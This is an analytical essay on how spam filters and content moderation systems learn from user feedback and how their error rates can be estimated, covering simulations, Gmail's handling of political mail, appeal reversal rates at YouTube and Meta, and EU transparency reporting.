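Virus Bulletin's *More than 50% of users regularly double-check for false positive spam filtering* (2008) reports that, in a poll of more than 1,000 visitors to its website, 52% regularly checked their spam folder and 12% never did. Visitors to a computer security site are probably more careful than most people.

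The simulation below shows what happens to a newsletter that a filter wrongly junks when most recipients give no feedback. In each round, the newsletter goes to 10,000 people, of whom 9,000 want it. The filter can't identify them and starts by junking 60% of the copies at random. It records a junked copy as spam unless the recipient clicks "not spam", which 2% of those who want it do. It records a delivered copy as good unless the recipient reports it, which 20% of those who don't want it do. In each later round, the filter junks the share of copies that it recorded as spam in the round before.

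In the first round, the filter junks 6,000 of the 10,000 copies, including 5,400 that recipients wanted. Recipients move 108 out of the junk folder. Of the 4,000 delivered copies, 400 are unwanted, and recipients report 80 of those as spam. The filter records 6,000 − 108 + 80 = 5,972 copies as spam, so it junks 59.7% in the next round.

| What the filter learns from | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 | Long run |
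|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks only | 60% | 59.7% | 59.5% | 59.2% | 52.6% |
| Clicks, but nobody opens the spam folder | 60% | 60.8% | 61.6% | 62.4% | 100% |
| Clicks, plus a poll on 5% of junked copies | 60% | 6.8% | 2.5% | 2.2% | 2.2% |

With clicks alone, the filter never gets close to delivering the newsletter to everyone who wants it. The share it junks settles at

a/(a + b),

where a is the share of delivered copies that recipients report (20% of 10%, or 2%) and b is the share of junked copies that they rescue (2% of 90%, or 1.8%). The result depends on how often people click as well as on how many want the newsletter.

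In the last row, the filter delivers a random 5% of the copies it would have junked, and the recipients are asked whether they want the newsletter. In the first round, that is 300 of 6,000 copies. If all 300 recipients answer, 270 say yes. The filter then estimates that 90% of the 6,000 copies were wanted and records only 600 as spam. The 80 reports from the inbox bring the total to 680, so the filter junks 6.8% of copies in the next round. If only a fifth of the recipients answered, as at Hotmail, the 90% estimate would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, which is still precise enough to show that most of the junked copies were wanted.

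A large service can sample much less than 5%. At Gmail, one in a million of the spam messages blocked each day would still be about 14,000 messages. Most junked mail really is spam, and some of it is dangerous to deliver. The service could have auditors judge suspected phishing instead of delivering it. The Hotmail panel avoided the problem from the start because Microsoft polled people about mail regardless of where the filter was going to put it.

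Sculley (2007) studied filters that learn from users who never check mail marked as spam. This one-sided feedback can severely weaken simple learning methods that adjust only when someone points out a mistake. An earlier remedy used extra labels, but often more than necessary. Sculley reduced the number with active learning, in which the filter selects the messages for people to label.

Cormack and Mojdeh, in *Autonomous Personal Filtering Improves Global Spam Filter Performance*, show that a personal filter can catch almost all spam by asking its user to label a small share of messages. On 123,100 messages from a 2008 spam-filtering contest, a commercial filter that received no feedback missed 6.64% of the spam. A personal filter that could request up to 1,000 labels missed 0.04% at the same false positive rate. Those labels were simulated and accurate, but a test on one person's real mail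 gave a similar result. The recipient labelled 1.4% of the messages, and the personal filter missed 0.04% of the spam, compared with 0.81% for a leading webmail service.

The webmail service had also sent 4.2% of that person's good mail to the spam folder. This surprised Cormack and Mojdeh, who checked one month by hand and found about 30 good messages there. This was a single unusual mailbox, in which 97% of the mail was spam, so we can't tell from it how the service performed for others.

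The same experiments trained filters only on another filter's verdicts, which is similar to assuming that every message users don't report was classified correctly. On the contest mail, a naive Bayes filter, which adds up the evidence from words and fragments, reduced missed spam from 6.64% to 0.29%. A logistic regression filter reduced it only to 5.98%, because it had learned to copy the mistakes of the commercial filter whose verdicts it was trained on.

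Training a new filter on the assumption that a message was classified correctly if no user corrected it can work when the mistakes follow no pattern the filter can detect. It is much riskier when they do follow a pattern, such as sending every email from one newsletter to spam, because the new filter can learn the pattern.

### Reports that are wrong or mean something else

People who do click also mislabel some messages, much as the volunteers did with the Enron mail. *Filtering Email Spam in the Presence of Noisy User Feedback* (Sculley and Cormack, 2008) tested how such mistakes affect filters. In earlier contests, filters trained on perfectly accurate labels had produced nearly perfect results. When Sculley and Cormack gave leading filters, including recent contest winners, labels with errors, some got worse and others stopped working properly.

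They then modified the filters to make them less sensitive to wrong labels. Cormack and Mojdeh later did this in two ways. They lowered the learning rate, which sets how far a single label can shift the filter. For logistic regression they cut it from 0.004 to 0.0005, so each label had an eighth of its former effect. They also used stronger regularisation, a penalty that discourages a filter from fitting every label too closely. Naive Bayes did not need such changes, since it was hardly affected when 5% of the labels were wrong, but it is a somewhat weaker method when the labels are accurate.

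The modifications in the 2008 study worked well when the wrong labels fell on messages at random, but much less well on the mistakes that real people make. To see why, suppose a filter has 1,000 labels for each of 100 legitimate newsletters, and 5,000 of the 100,000 labels are wrong. If the mistakes are spread evenly, each newsletter has about 50 wrong labels, and a filter that follows the majority classifies all 100 correctly. If the same 5,000 mistakes are split evenly among only eight newsletters, each of those has 625 wrong labels, and the filter marks all eight as spam.

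*Genre-based decomposition of email class noise* (2009) reports that people's mistakes in labeling email depend substantially on a message's content. It also reports that software that flags labels a classifier confidently disagrees with tends to find the messages people are likely to get wrong. Another user asked to re-check such a message may therefore make the same mistake.

Some incorrect spam reports come from users misunderstanding the button rather than misjudging the message. In ClickZ's *Survey Highlights E-mail Feedback-Loop Woes*, 47% of people believed the "report spam" button unsubscribes them from a mailing list, and 21% thought it told the sender to send them more useful mail. The belief about unsubscribing was understandable, because when the columnist reported a test message in Gmail, a notice appeared that Gmail would try to unsubscribe them.

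Google defines spam as anything the user doesn't want, according to Taylor and colleagues. By that definition, a person who reports a newsletter to get rid of it has labelled their own copy correctly. The label becomes misleading when the filter applies it to other subscribers, because newsletters are often gray mail, which some recipients want and others don't. Taylor and colleagues therefore favoured deciding separately for each user whether a message is spam.

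### Organised reporting

Reports can also be deliberately false. *Attacks against machine learning* (2018), by Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research, describes large-scale attempts to skew Gmail's classifier with false feedback.

One defence, which *Trusting spam reporters* (2008) proposes, is to give more weight to people whose past reports have been reliable. Suppose 200 ordinary users judge a message and 160 call it spam, while 300 accounts working together call it good. In a simple count, 32% of the votes are for spam. If each of the 300 accounts has a tenth of the usual weight because of its poor record, spam's share of the weighted vote is 70%.

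The system may also discount honest people with unusual tastes. If it measures reliability by agreement with the majority, someone who enjoys mail that most people report will lose influence over time. The Hotmail panel's random invitations and limit on votes don't carry this risk.

The filter's designers also have to consider what spammers can learn from it. Taylor and colleagues thought about sorting the spam folder to put the most doubtful messages first, which would help users find mail wrongly marked as spam. They saw that this order would also help spammers, who regularly test whether their messages get through.

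Despite these problems, Bursztein calls users a service's best allies, because they can quickly spot subtle abuse such as spam aimed at particular people. A random sample would almost never include such a message.

### The complaint limit for senders

User reports also affect the companies that send mail. Google's *Email sender guidelines* tell senders to keep their spam rate below 0.10% and never let it reach 0.30%. Google warns that a high rate leads Gmail to mark more of the sender's mail as spam and that recovery can take time. Senders above 0.3% also lose access to help with delivery problems, which Google calls mitigation.

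A sender can reach these limits with only a few complaints. A company that sends 5,000 messages a day, roughly Google's threshold for a bulk sender, reaches 0.3% with 15 complaints. If its long-run rate is 0.2%, it will get at least 15 complaints by chance on about one day in 12.

The rate is a share of the mail that reaches the inboxes of engaged recipients, according to Google's help page for senders. Like Microsoft's complaint rate, it can therefore look low when the filter is junking much of the sender's mail. A high rate can even drop suddenly to zero for this reason, and a sender who watches only the complaint rate would mistake the drop for an improvement.

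When Gmail junks some of a sender's mail, the complaint rate on the rest falls if Gmail keeps delivering to the people who like the sender. Suppose a charity emails 100,000 people. The 20,000 keen supporters complain about 0.05% of messages and the other 80,000 complain about 0.35%, so the overall rate is 0.29%. If Gmail delivers only the supporters' mail to the inbox, the rate falls to 0.05%.

| | Messages in the inbox | Complaints | Spam rate |
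|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail delivers everything | 100,000 | 290 | 0.29% |
| Gmail delivers only to keen supporters | 20,000 | 10 | 0.05% |

In the second row, the charity is well within Google's limit, but 80% of its mail is in the spam folder. Many of the other 80,000 people may have wanted it, since more than 99% of them didn't complain when they received it. Google would have to ask a random sample of them to find out.

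### The dispute over American political mail

Republicans in the United States have long accused Gmail of unfairly sending their fundraising mail to spam. Much of the argument draws on *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms* (Iqbal, Khan and colleagues, 2022), a North Carolina State University study of the 2020 election. The researchers created 102 new email accounts, 34 each on Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo, and signed them up for mail from both presidential candidates and 234 candidates for Congress. The accounts received 318,108 messages from July to November 2020.

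The researchers left 22 accounts on each service untouched. In these accounts, Gmail junked 67.6% of the mail from Republicans and 8.2% of the mail from Democrats. Outlook junked more of the Democratic mail (95.8%) than the Republican mail (75.4%), and Yahoo also junked more Democratic mail, by 14.2 percentage points. The invented age, sex and ethnicity of the account holders made no difference.

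In the remaining accounts, the researchers imitated users. They read all the mail in some accounts, moved everything from the inbox to spam in others, and moved everything from spam to the inbox in the rest. Reading the mail had almost no effect on any service, but moving messages changed Gmail's behaviour a lot.

| Gmail accounts | Democratic mail junked | Republican mail junked |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 8.2% | 67.6% |
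| After moving inbox mail to spam five times | 54.2% | 83.9% |
| After moving spam to the inbox five times | 0% | 5.3% |

Outlook's filtering changed little when the researchers moved emails out of the junk folder. The share of emails it marked as junk fell by only 5 percentage points for Democrats and 8.3 percentage points for Republicans.

Google denied discriminating and replied that its filters reflect what users do, not the sender's politics. The table supports part of this reply, because Gmail quickly adapted to the account holder's wishes. Those wishes don't explain the gap in the untouched accounts, whose owners hadn't expressed any. For those accounts, Gmail had to rely on other people's clicks and other signals.

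Iqbal and colleagues suggest that the filters may have learned the difference from voters who marked some campaigns' mail as spam, and write that they have no reason to believe the companies created it deliberately. They also compared Republican and Democratic messages with similar length, links, images and other features, and separately compared messages on similar topics. Gmail's gap remained above 40 points in every comparison, and they concluded that the sender's political affiliation appears to play some role.

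That conclusion goes further than the comparison allows, because two similar messages can come from senders with very different complaint records. The researchers had no access to those records. They also left the sending servers out of the analysis, reasoning that both parties used large marketing firms that Gmail was unlikely to penalise. But the parties shared only two of their four main firms, and Gmail calculates reputation by IP address and domain.

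Relying on user feedback doesn't guarantee fair treatment either. Suppose two campaigns each send mail that 90% of recipients want, as in the simulation, but recipients report 20% of the unwanted messages from the first campaign and only 5% from the second. The filter then junks about 53% of the first campaign's mail and 22% of the second's. If Republican mail started with a worse reputation in 2020, the shortage of labels on mail in the spam folder could have kept it there.

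Comparing the two parties' false positive rates is a better test of fairness than comparing their overall junking rates, which could differ even under a fair filter if recipients want one party's mail less. Google could measure the false positive rates with a panel like Hotmail's. If the true rates were 5% for one party and 10% for the other, about 430 wanted messages from each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

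### Complaints, courts and the new programme

The Republican National Committee took its case to the Federal Election Commission and to court. Along with two other Republican committees, it argued that Gmail's filtering had in effect helped Democrats. Greenwood (2026) reports in *Google to Let Political Campaigns Bypass Gmail's Spam Filters* that the commission dismissed the complaint.

The RNC sued Google in October 2022 (Colvin and Liedtke, *Is Google sending Republican fundraising emails to your spam folder?*, 2022). The RNC cited the North Carolina study, but its own evidence was about timing. It alleged that Gmail had diverted its mail to spam for a short period each month from February to September 2022. Courthouse News' *RNC asks to reboot email discrimination case against Google* (2025) reports that this tended to happen at the end of the month.

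Goldman (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC's Lawsuit Over Gmail's Spam Filter*, harshly criticises the RNC's use of the study and notes that its authors objected to how the RNC had read it. Goldman also quotes a summary of the RNC's later allegations that the diversions stopped once it sued, even though it was sending more mail before the November election. The RNC also emphasised that it had targeted people who had recently and frequently engaged with its mail, which should have kept complaints low.

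If these allegations are accurate, complaints alone don't easily explain the pattern. Volume might explain part of it, since Iqbal and colleagues found that Gmail sent a larger share of both parties' mail to spam in weeks when the parties sent more, but volume doesn't fit with the diversions stopping in October. A fault in the filter, or a change in how either side handled the mail, could have produced the same timing without a political motive. Daily complaint counts and filter logs would be much better evidence than the dates.

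The courts did not rule on that question. On 16 January 2026, three Ninth Circuit judges upheld the dismissal of *Republican National Committee v. Google Inc*. Under California law, the RNC's claims mostly failed because it wasn't a Gmail user and had no suitable relationship with Google. It couldn't get an injunction because, by its own account, the diversions had stopped. The judges added that a legal duty towards senders could deter useful spam filtering. TechFreedom, which filed a brief supporting Google, had argued that courts are not equipped to second-guess probabilistic filters.

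The ruling shows only that the RNC had no valid claim under the laws it relied on, not that Gmail treated the RNC's mail correctly.

A later episode gives Republicans a stronger argument that the filter doesn't simply follow users. *Email spam filters cost GOP fundraisers estimated $117M in donations last year* (Barrabi, 2026) reports that in September 2025 Google stopped using a spam blocklist that had been wrongly flagging mail from WinRed, a Republican fundraising platform. A consulting firm had alerted Google at the end of June. Cameron Ellis and Lars Powell, two university researchers, estimated that first-time donations through WinRed were 75% below normal between the alert and the change. They also found an 83% drop linked to Outlook earlier that year.

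The estimated total of $117 million is less certain than the fault itself. It equals about $820 for each of the 142,126 missing first-time donations, so it probably includes later gifts that those donors might have made. It also depends on what donations would normally have been in the year after a presidential election. A faulty blocklist can do as much damage as deliberate political filtering, but it isn't evidence of political intent.

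Google has twice tried giving political campaigns a separate route to the inbox. Word to the Wise's *Gmail Program for Election Mail* (2022) quotes Google's request to the Federal Election Commission, which describes a pilot that would rely mainly on direct feedback from recipients instead of Gmail's usual spam detection. Participating campaigns would also learn what share of their mail reached the inbox. This design supplies the missing labels because recipients see the mail before the filter learns whether to junk it. The pilot ran from 13 September 2022 to 31 January 2023, according to Google's *Gmail Verified Sender Program Pilot technical implementation*.

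In August 2026 Google announced a programme to verify political email senders, due to start on 8 September, eight weeks before the midterm elections. Greenwood reports that candidates, parties and political committees can join after identity and background checks. Gmail then delivers their mail to personal inboxes as long as it follows Google's policies and users mark no more than 0.3% of it as spam over 14 days.

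Mike Hahn of Frontline Strategies, a Republican fundraising firm, called the change "long overdue". Kenneth Pennington, a Democratic strategist, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Google had created a "VIP lane" that would flood users with unwanted mail. Google responded that users remain in control of their inboxes.

The complaint rate is more informative under this programme because Gmail no longer hides much of the mail from the people who might complain. The 14-day period also keeps senders from being judged on a single bad day. But most people who dislike a message ignore or delete it. If 2% of the recipients who don't want a campaign's mail report it, the campaign can stay at the 0.3% limit while 15% of all its recipients don't want the mail. If 1% report it, that figure is 30%.

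## What appeals reveal about errors and what they hide

Platforms log how many decisions people appeal and how many of those appeals succeed. The share that succeed is the reversal rate. It covers only decisions that the people affected chose to appeal, so it can differ from the error rate across all decisions, which companies estimate by auditing a random sample.

Suppose a platform removes 1,000,000 posts and 10% of the removals are wrong. Appeals come from 5% of the people whose posts broke no rule and from 1% of the others. The platform's reviewers decide every appeal correctly.

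| | Wrongful removals | Correct removals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removals | 100,000 | 900,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Appeals | 5,000 | 9,000 | 14,000 |
| Successful appeals | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |

The reversal rate is 5,000 of 14,000, or about 36%. Successful appeals amount to 0.5% of removals. Neither figure is close to the true error rate of 10%, and 95,000 of the 100,000 mistakes are never reviewed on appeal.

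If e is the share of removals that are wrong, a the share of wrongly treated people who appeal, and b the share of everyone else who does, the reversal rate is

ea/(ea + (1 − e)b).

The reversal rate equals the error rate only when people are equally likely to appeal wrong and correct decisions. The platform can't work out its error rate from the reversal rate without knowing how much more likely people are to appeal when it was wrong. Filters with very different error rates could all have a reversal rate of 36%.

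| Chance of appealing a wrongful removal, compared with a correct one | Share of removals that are wrong |
|---|---|
| The same | 36% |
| 5 times as high | 10% |
| 20 times as high | 2.7% |

The reversal rate can also change even if the filter stays the same. If a longer appeal form prevented half of the appeals from people whose posts did break the rules, and no others, the rate in the example would rise from 36% to 53%.

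Counting successful appeals can also mislead because some groups appeal more readily than others. Suppose a platform removes 100,000 posts in each of two languages. In the first, 5% of removals are wrong and users appeal 10% of those mistakes, which makes 500 successful appeals. In the second, 20% are wrong but users appeal only 2% of those mistakes, which makes 400, so the language with four times as many mistakes has fewer successful appeals.

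A platform can fix this by auditing a random sample of the removals that nobody appealed. In the first example, a sample of 1,000 would contain about 96 mistakes. Applying that rate to all 986,000 unappealed removals and adding the 5,000 successful appeals gives about 100,000 wrongful removals, the correct total.

### The advice Facebook received in 2019

In 2018 Facebook set up the Data Transparency Advisory Group, seven outside academics who assessed the figures in its enforcement reports. Facebook paid them a fixed fee in advance, so their pay didn't depend on their conclusions, according to Princeton University's *Facebook Data Transparency Advisory Group Releases Final Report* (2019). The group wanted Facebook to publish reversal rates but warned, as quoted by Davy, that "they should not stand in as the sole public metric of accuracy". Its first recommendation was to publish accuracy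 rates as well.

In May 2019, Facebook began reporting how much content people appealed and how much it restored, as announced in *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (Plumb, 2019). Facebook put off reporting an accuracy rate. *Exploring feedback from data and governance experts* (Facebook, 2019) explains that a correct decision is hard to define because reasonable people disagree about whether some posts break the rules.

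That difficulty also affects reversal rates just as much, because whoever decides an appeal has to judge the same ambiguous posts. By 2025 Meta was publishing the precision of its removals, so it had evidently found a definition it could use.

The group also suggested comparing reviewers' judgements with how users understand the rules. Facebook declined because its research suggested that users often don't know or understand the rules. This is another reason to be careful with appeals, since some people appeal in good faith after breaking a rule they had never heard of, and others accept a wrongful removal because they assume they broke a rule.

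Appeals can still provide clues about errors. When Meta's actions against nudity roughly doubled in late 2024, total appeals stayed level but successful appeals more than doubled. Davy infers that Meta was wrongly acting on more posts, which is probably right. Even at the same precision, though, doubling the actions would double the wrongful ones. Only the increase beyond a doubling is a hint that the filter had become less precise, and a more lenient appeals team could also explain it.

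### When YouTube's reviewers went home

YouTube's software normally flags suspicious videos, and people decide what to do with most of them. In March 2020, early in the pandemic, YouTube announced that it was reducing staff in its offices and would start letting software remove some videos without human review. It warned that some of those videos might not break any rule and that appeals would take longer. It also said it would not issue strikes, the penalties that can eventually close a channel, for these removals unless it was highly confident that the video broke its rules.

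YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that, with fewer reviewers, the company could either act only on the flags they could check, which would leave more harmful videos up, or let software act alone, which would take down more innocent ones. It chose the second and deliberately accepted lower accuracy in violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled.

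The risk was large because YouTube's automated flags are much less accurate than its removals. In an ordinary quarter, reviewers clear millions of flagged videos.

The table shows the quarters before and after the change, plus a later quarter that Google had published by early 2025. The 2020 figures come from YouTube's reports, as cited in the BBC's *YouTube video removals doubled during lockdown* (2020) and Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* (2020). The later figures come from Google's *Transparency Report*.

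| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 | Later quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million | 9.5 million |
| Appeals | 165,941 | 325,439 | 482,453 |
| Appeals as a share of removals | 2.7% | 2.9% | 5.1% |
| Videos reinstated | 41,000 | 161,000 | 72,301 |
| Reversal rate | 25% | 49% | 15% |
| Reinstated videos as a share of removals | 0.67% | 1.41% | 0.76% |

YouTube wrote that it had removed more than twice as many videos as in the previous quarter, but these figures give 1.9 times.

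The doubled reversal rate is good evidence that more removals were wrong, but it doesn't show how many. If people were five times as likely to appeal a wrongful removal as a correct one in both quarters, the share of removals that were wrong rose from about 6% to 16%. If they were 20 times as likely, it rose from 1.6% to 4.7%. Under the first assumption, YouTube would have wrongly removed about 1.9 million videos in the spring quarter and reinstated fewer than one in ten of them on appeal. The BBC reports that three-quarters of the removed videos had ten views or fewer, so many owners may not have bothered to appeal.

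Both estimates assume that people's reasons for appealing stayed the same, but YouTube had changed one of them. People who knew their video broke the rules had less reason to appeal if the removal didn't come with a strike. Fewer hopeless appeals would have raised the reversal rate even if removals were just as accurate. I doubt this is the full explanation, though, because YouTube admitted that it had traded accuracy for speed.

 

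Outsiders had little else to go on, because YouTube's published view rate doesn't count wrongful removals.

In September 2020 YouTube began to bring more reviewers back. Its chief product officer, Neal Mohan, told the Financial Times that machines "couldn't be as precise as humans", according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Bringing More Human Mods Back To Work After Coronavirus-Related Pause* (2020). Mohan said people were needed for nuanced decisions, especially about hate speech, medical misinformation and harassment. But in April 2021, with infections rising in some parts of the world, YouTube (2021) told users it would continue to rely more on technology.

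Facebook apparently made the opposite choice in spring 2020 and removed less. Tubefilter, citing the news site Protocol, reports that removals of suicide-related content fell by 79% and removals of child sexual abuse material by almost half. If much of that material stayed up, appeals would have revealed little of it, because the people who posted it had nothing to appeal.

### Comparing reversal rates

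In the later quarter, YouTube reversed a much smaller share of appealed removals than at the start of 2020, but reinstated videos made up a slightly larger share of all removals. The lower reversal rate suggests that removals had become more accurate, while the larger share reinstated suggests the opposite. The error rate may not have changed, because the share of removals that were appealed had nearly doubled.

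YouTube told Tubefilter (2020) that it measures its success partly by how often users appeal. A low appeal rate is an unreliable sign of success, because a platform can lower the rate by making the appeal button hard to find.

YouTube's quarterly counts of appeals and reinstatements include some for removals from the quarter before, because people have 30 days to appeal and YouTube counts each appeal and reinstatement in the quarter when it happens. Google has also had to correct the counts. In June 2020, it took out appeals against actions other than removals, such as age restrictions, and some reinstatements for late 2019 that it had recorded by mistake. It later cut the reinstatement count for the third quarter of 2023 from 31,183 to 26,483 because a bug had inflated it.

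Differences in reversal rates between companies are even harder to interpret. Maynard's blog post *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* tabulates the reports that large platforms must file in the European Union. In the second half of 2025, YouTube reversed its original decision in 9.6% of the complaints it ruled on, TikTok in 46.2% and the shopping site SHEIN in 93.5%. Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing in these reports to a self-graded error rate.

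The reversal rate on appeal is a poor measure of how accurate a service's decisions are. YouTube reported about 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints", far more than any other service. If it receives that many unfounded complaints, its reversal rate will be low however accurate its removals are. SHEIN reversed 93.5% of the decisions that sellers and customers complained about, but that doesn't mean 93.5% of all its decisions were wrong.

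### The Colombian police cartoon

Appeals are much better at exposing a single mistake that software repeats many times. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) describes such a mistake and how Meta failed to act on the appeals that revealed it.

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user posted a cartoon that imitated the crest of Colombia's national police and showed three officers beating someone on the ground. The cartoon broke no rule, but a reviewer mistakenly added it to one of Meta's matching banks, which held material from criminal organisations. This happened even though Meta requires two reviewers to agree before an image enters such a bank. Software then automatically removed copies of the cartoon, including the user's post in January 2022. That post had only three views, and nobody had reported it.

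On Facebook, 215 people appealed against removals of the cartoon, and 210 won. Reviewers had in effect relabelled the cartoon as allowed 210 times, but each decision restored only one copy. The image stayed in the bank, so the software went on treating every other copy as forbidden.

Meta had a system for spotting banked images with many successful appeals, and it alerted engineers around the time of the January removal. A month later, nobody had reviewed the image. Meta removed it from the bank and restored the remaining copies only after the Board chose the case.

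The image was the same in every appeal, so the five failed appeals were all wrongly refused, and the people deciding were wrong about 2% of the time. The user who went to the Board had lost an appeal because Meta upheld the removal under a different rule, which Meta later admitted was also wrong.

Meta counted how many copies it had removed but barred the Board from publishing the number, arguing that the figure didn't accurately reflect the quality of its matching systems. If 5% of the people affected appealed, as in the first example, 215 appeals would mean about 4,300 removals. Even if all 4,300 had happened on one day, out of four million removals in total, a random audit of 500 removals from that day would more likely than not have included none of them.

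A few appeals would have been enough to reveal the mistake with the cartoon. Suppose reviewers restore a harmless image 98% of the time and wrongly restore a forbidden one 5% of the time, and their decisions are independent. The first three appeals would then all succeed 94% of the time for a harmless image, but only about once in 8,000 times for a forbidden one. Sending an image back for review after three straight successful appeals would therefore catch most such mistakes and raise very few false alarms.

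The Oversight Board recommended that Meta reassess banked images that are often appealed, and often successfully, set time limits for removing images banked by mistake, and publish the banks' error rates for each policy. Meta partly accepted the first recommendation in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in June 2023. It planned to introduce the change bank by bank and expected more teams to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker". This feature pauses enforcement against a group of matching items once a small number of appeals have succeeded and the success rate is high enough. Enforcement stays paused until someone reviews the items again.

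The circuit breaker improves on the alert because it stops the removals even if nobody reads the message. But if reviewers wrongly granted the first appeals, copies of a forbidden image can spread during the pause.

Meta agreed to set a time limit for every bank, but not the same limit for all of them. For some established banks, it already flagged items that drew a high rate of appeals within 48 hours as candidates for another review and possible removal. Meta refused to publish error rates for the banks, saying they could confuse readers because a later step may correct an earlier error. In the cartoon's case, the later step corrected 210 copies but did not fix the original error.

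### Disputes outside the platform

People in the European Union can also take disputes to independent bodies. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, decides whether Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest followed their own rules. Users pay nothing, and platforms don't have to obey its decisions. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), the Centre received more than 24,000 disputes from April 2025 to March 2026, and about 12,400 of them were eligible.

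| Outcome | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Centre saw the content and disagreed with the platform | 1,714 |
| Centre saw the content and agreed with the platform | 1,193 |
| Platform didn't send the content, so the user won by default | 7,378 |

The Centre disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases where it could see the content. These cases include only decisions that someone objected to strongly enough to dispute, so the figure doesn't measure the platforms' overall error rate. The Centre overturned 187 Facebook removals in a year, while Meta estimated from its own audit that there were more than 36 million wrongful removals on Facebook worldwide in one quarter.

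The 59% also depends on who files disputes. Nearly half of the cases that the Centre reviewed concerned posts that someone had reported as hate speech and the platform had left up. The Centre disagreed with the platform in 70% of those cases and 48% of the rest. More than 1,000 of the reviewed cases came from three campaign groups, which look for hateful posts and have an incentive to submit clear examples. Another organisation filed hundreds of disputes over racist comments about a football match between Liverpool and Galatasaray, and won all of the first 20.

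The platforms influence the figure too, because they supplied the content in only 28% of decided cases. They could have been wrong in anywhere from 17% of all decided disputes, if they were right in every case where they sent nothing, to 88%, if they were wrong in every such case.

Default decisions probably also explain why platforms lost 85.5% of the out-of-court disputes decided in the second half of 2025, a figure reported in Maynard's post. Maynard interprets it as users winning once an outside body decides. At Appeals Centre Europe, users won 88% of decisions, but most of those wins came without anyone looking at the content.

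The gap is widest for suspended accounts. People sent the Centre more than 14,000 requests about suspensions, and over 5,000 were eligible, but it received the content and reached a decision in fewer than 150. The Centre asks platforms for the last post that supposedly broke the rules, but they sometimes reply that they can't find it or send only the text of the user's profile. The Centre sided with the user in 35% of the suspensions it could review, but these cases can't represent the other 97% of eligible requests because they are so few and depend on what the platforms chose or managed to send.

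The disputes are more useful for showing where to look for errors. The Slovak group digiQ won 84% of its reviewed cases, most of them about hate speech in Slovak that the platforms' filters had missed or never assessed. A platform could follow up by having Slovak speakers label a random sample of Slovak posts. It could also give the Centre the posts behind 400 randomly chosen suspensions, which would be enough to estimate the share of wrongful suspensions to within about five percentage points.

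## Outside checks on the companies' own figures

Readers of a platform's published error rates usually have to trust that the company drew a fair sample and labelled it well. The Oversight Board tried for years to confirm that Meta had run one particular audit, but never saw enough evidence to do so.

### The breast cancer case

In 2020 Meta's software removed an Instagram post with photographs of breast cancer symptoms, even though Meta's rules allow nudity in posts that raise awareness of the disease. Meta's *Case on breast cancer symptoms and nudity* explains that the software detected the words "breast cancer", but Meta can't exempt every post that contains them because people add the words to forbidden images to get past the filter. The software also had few examples to learn from, since posts about breast cancer are rare compared with forbidden nudity.

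Meta had already restored the post when the Oversight Board overturned the removal in January 2021. The Board recommended that Meta "continuously analyze a statistically representative sample of automated content removal decisions", reverse the mistakes it found and learn from them. Meta's published reply did not address this recommendation separately. In January 2023, the Board's tracker listed Meta's response as "implementing fully". The tracker also listed the audit among the measures that Meta said it had introduced or already carried out, but for which Meta had published no proof.

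The Oversight Board was harsher in May 2025, when it decided 15 more cases of removed posts about breast cancer. Its *Breast Cancer Awareness Content* (2025) concludes that Meta never addressed the recommendation, because the company had merged it with another about detecting text in images. Meta restored all 15 posts after the Board asked about them.

Meta reported that in four weeks of spring 2023, its improved software sent human reviewers 1,000 posts that it would previously have removed. Neither that figure nor the 15 cases show how many legitimate posts the software was still removing, though the cases do show that it was still removing some.

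Even the audit the Board wanted could easily have missed this problem. Meta took 66.6 million actions against nudity and sexual content in late 2024, around the time it removed the 15 posts. If 10,000 of those actions were wrongful removals of breast cancer posts, a random sample of 5,000 would probably contain one or none. Meta would need a separate sample of removed posts that mention breast cancer. About 400 posts would be enough to estimate the share that were wrongly removed to within five percentage points.

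The precision figures Meta now publishes are evidence that it audits samples of its removals. They don't show whether it samples automated removals separately, or whether it restores posts that its auditors find it should not have removed.

### What European law asks for

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation (Article 15(1)(e)). Very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must break these indicators down by official language (Article 42(2)(c)).

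*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* provides a common template for the reports. The template covers the accuracy, precision and recall of each automated system, how the company calculated them, and a measure of exposure, such as prevalence.

Davy argues that the law mostly requires counts of removals and appeals because the Commission started from what companies were already publishing. In 2020 it asked them which figures their voluntary reports contained, and the final legal list looks very similar. Davy also writes that the template regulation "did not touch on metric definitions". This is too dismissive, since the template requires precision and recall by name, but Davy is right that it doesn't define them. It doesn't specify which items a company should test or how to choose them.

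The template's wording on recall is also confused. It calls for recall "for automatically removed content", but measuring recall also requires looking for violations among the content a company left up, and each company can decide where to look.

### The first harmonised reports

Very large platforms had to publish their first transparency reports using the new template by the end of February 2026, covering July to December 2025. According to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026), readers can now easily compare how many moderation decisions different platforms make. It is much harder to compare how accurate those decisions are.

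*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the figures from eight platforms. The last column of the table is calculated from the other three and does not appear in the reports. The calculation is valid if a company measured all three on the same items, and the results are approximate because some companies rounded their figures.

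| Service | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations among tested items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | under 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
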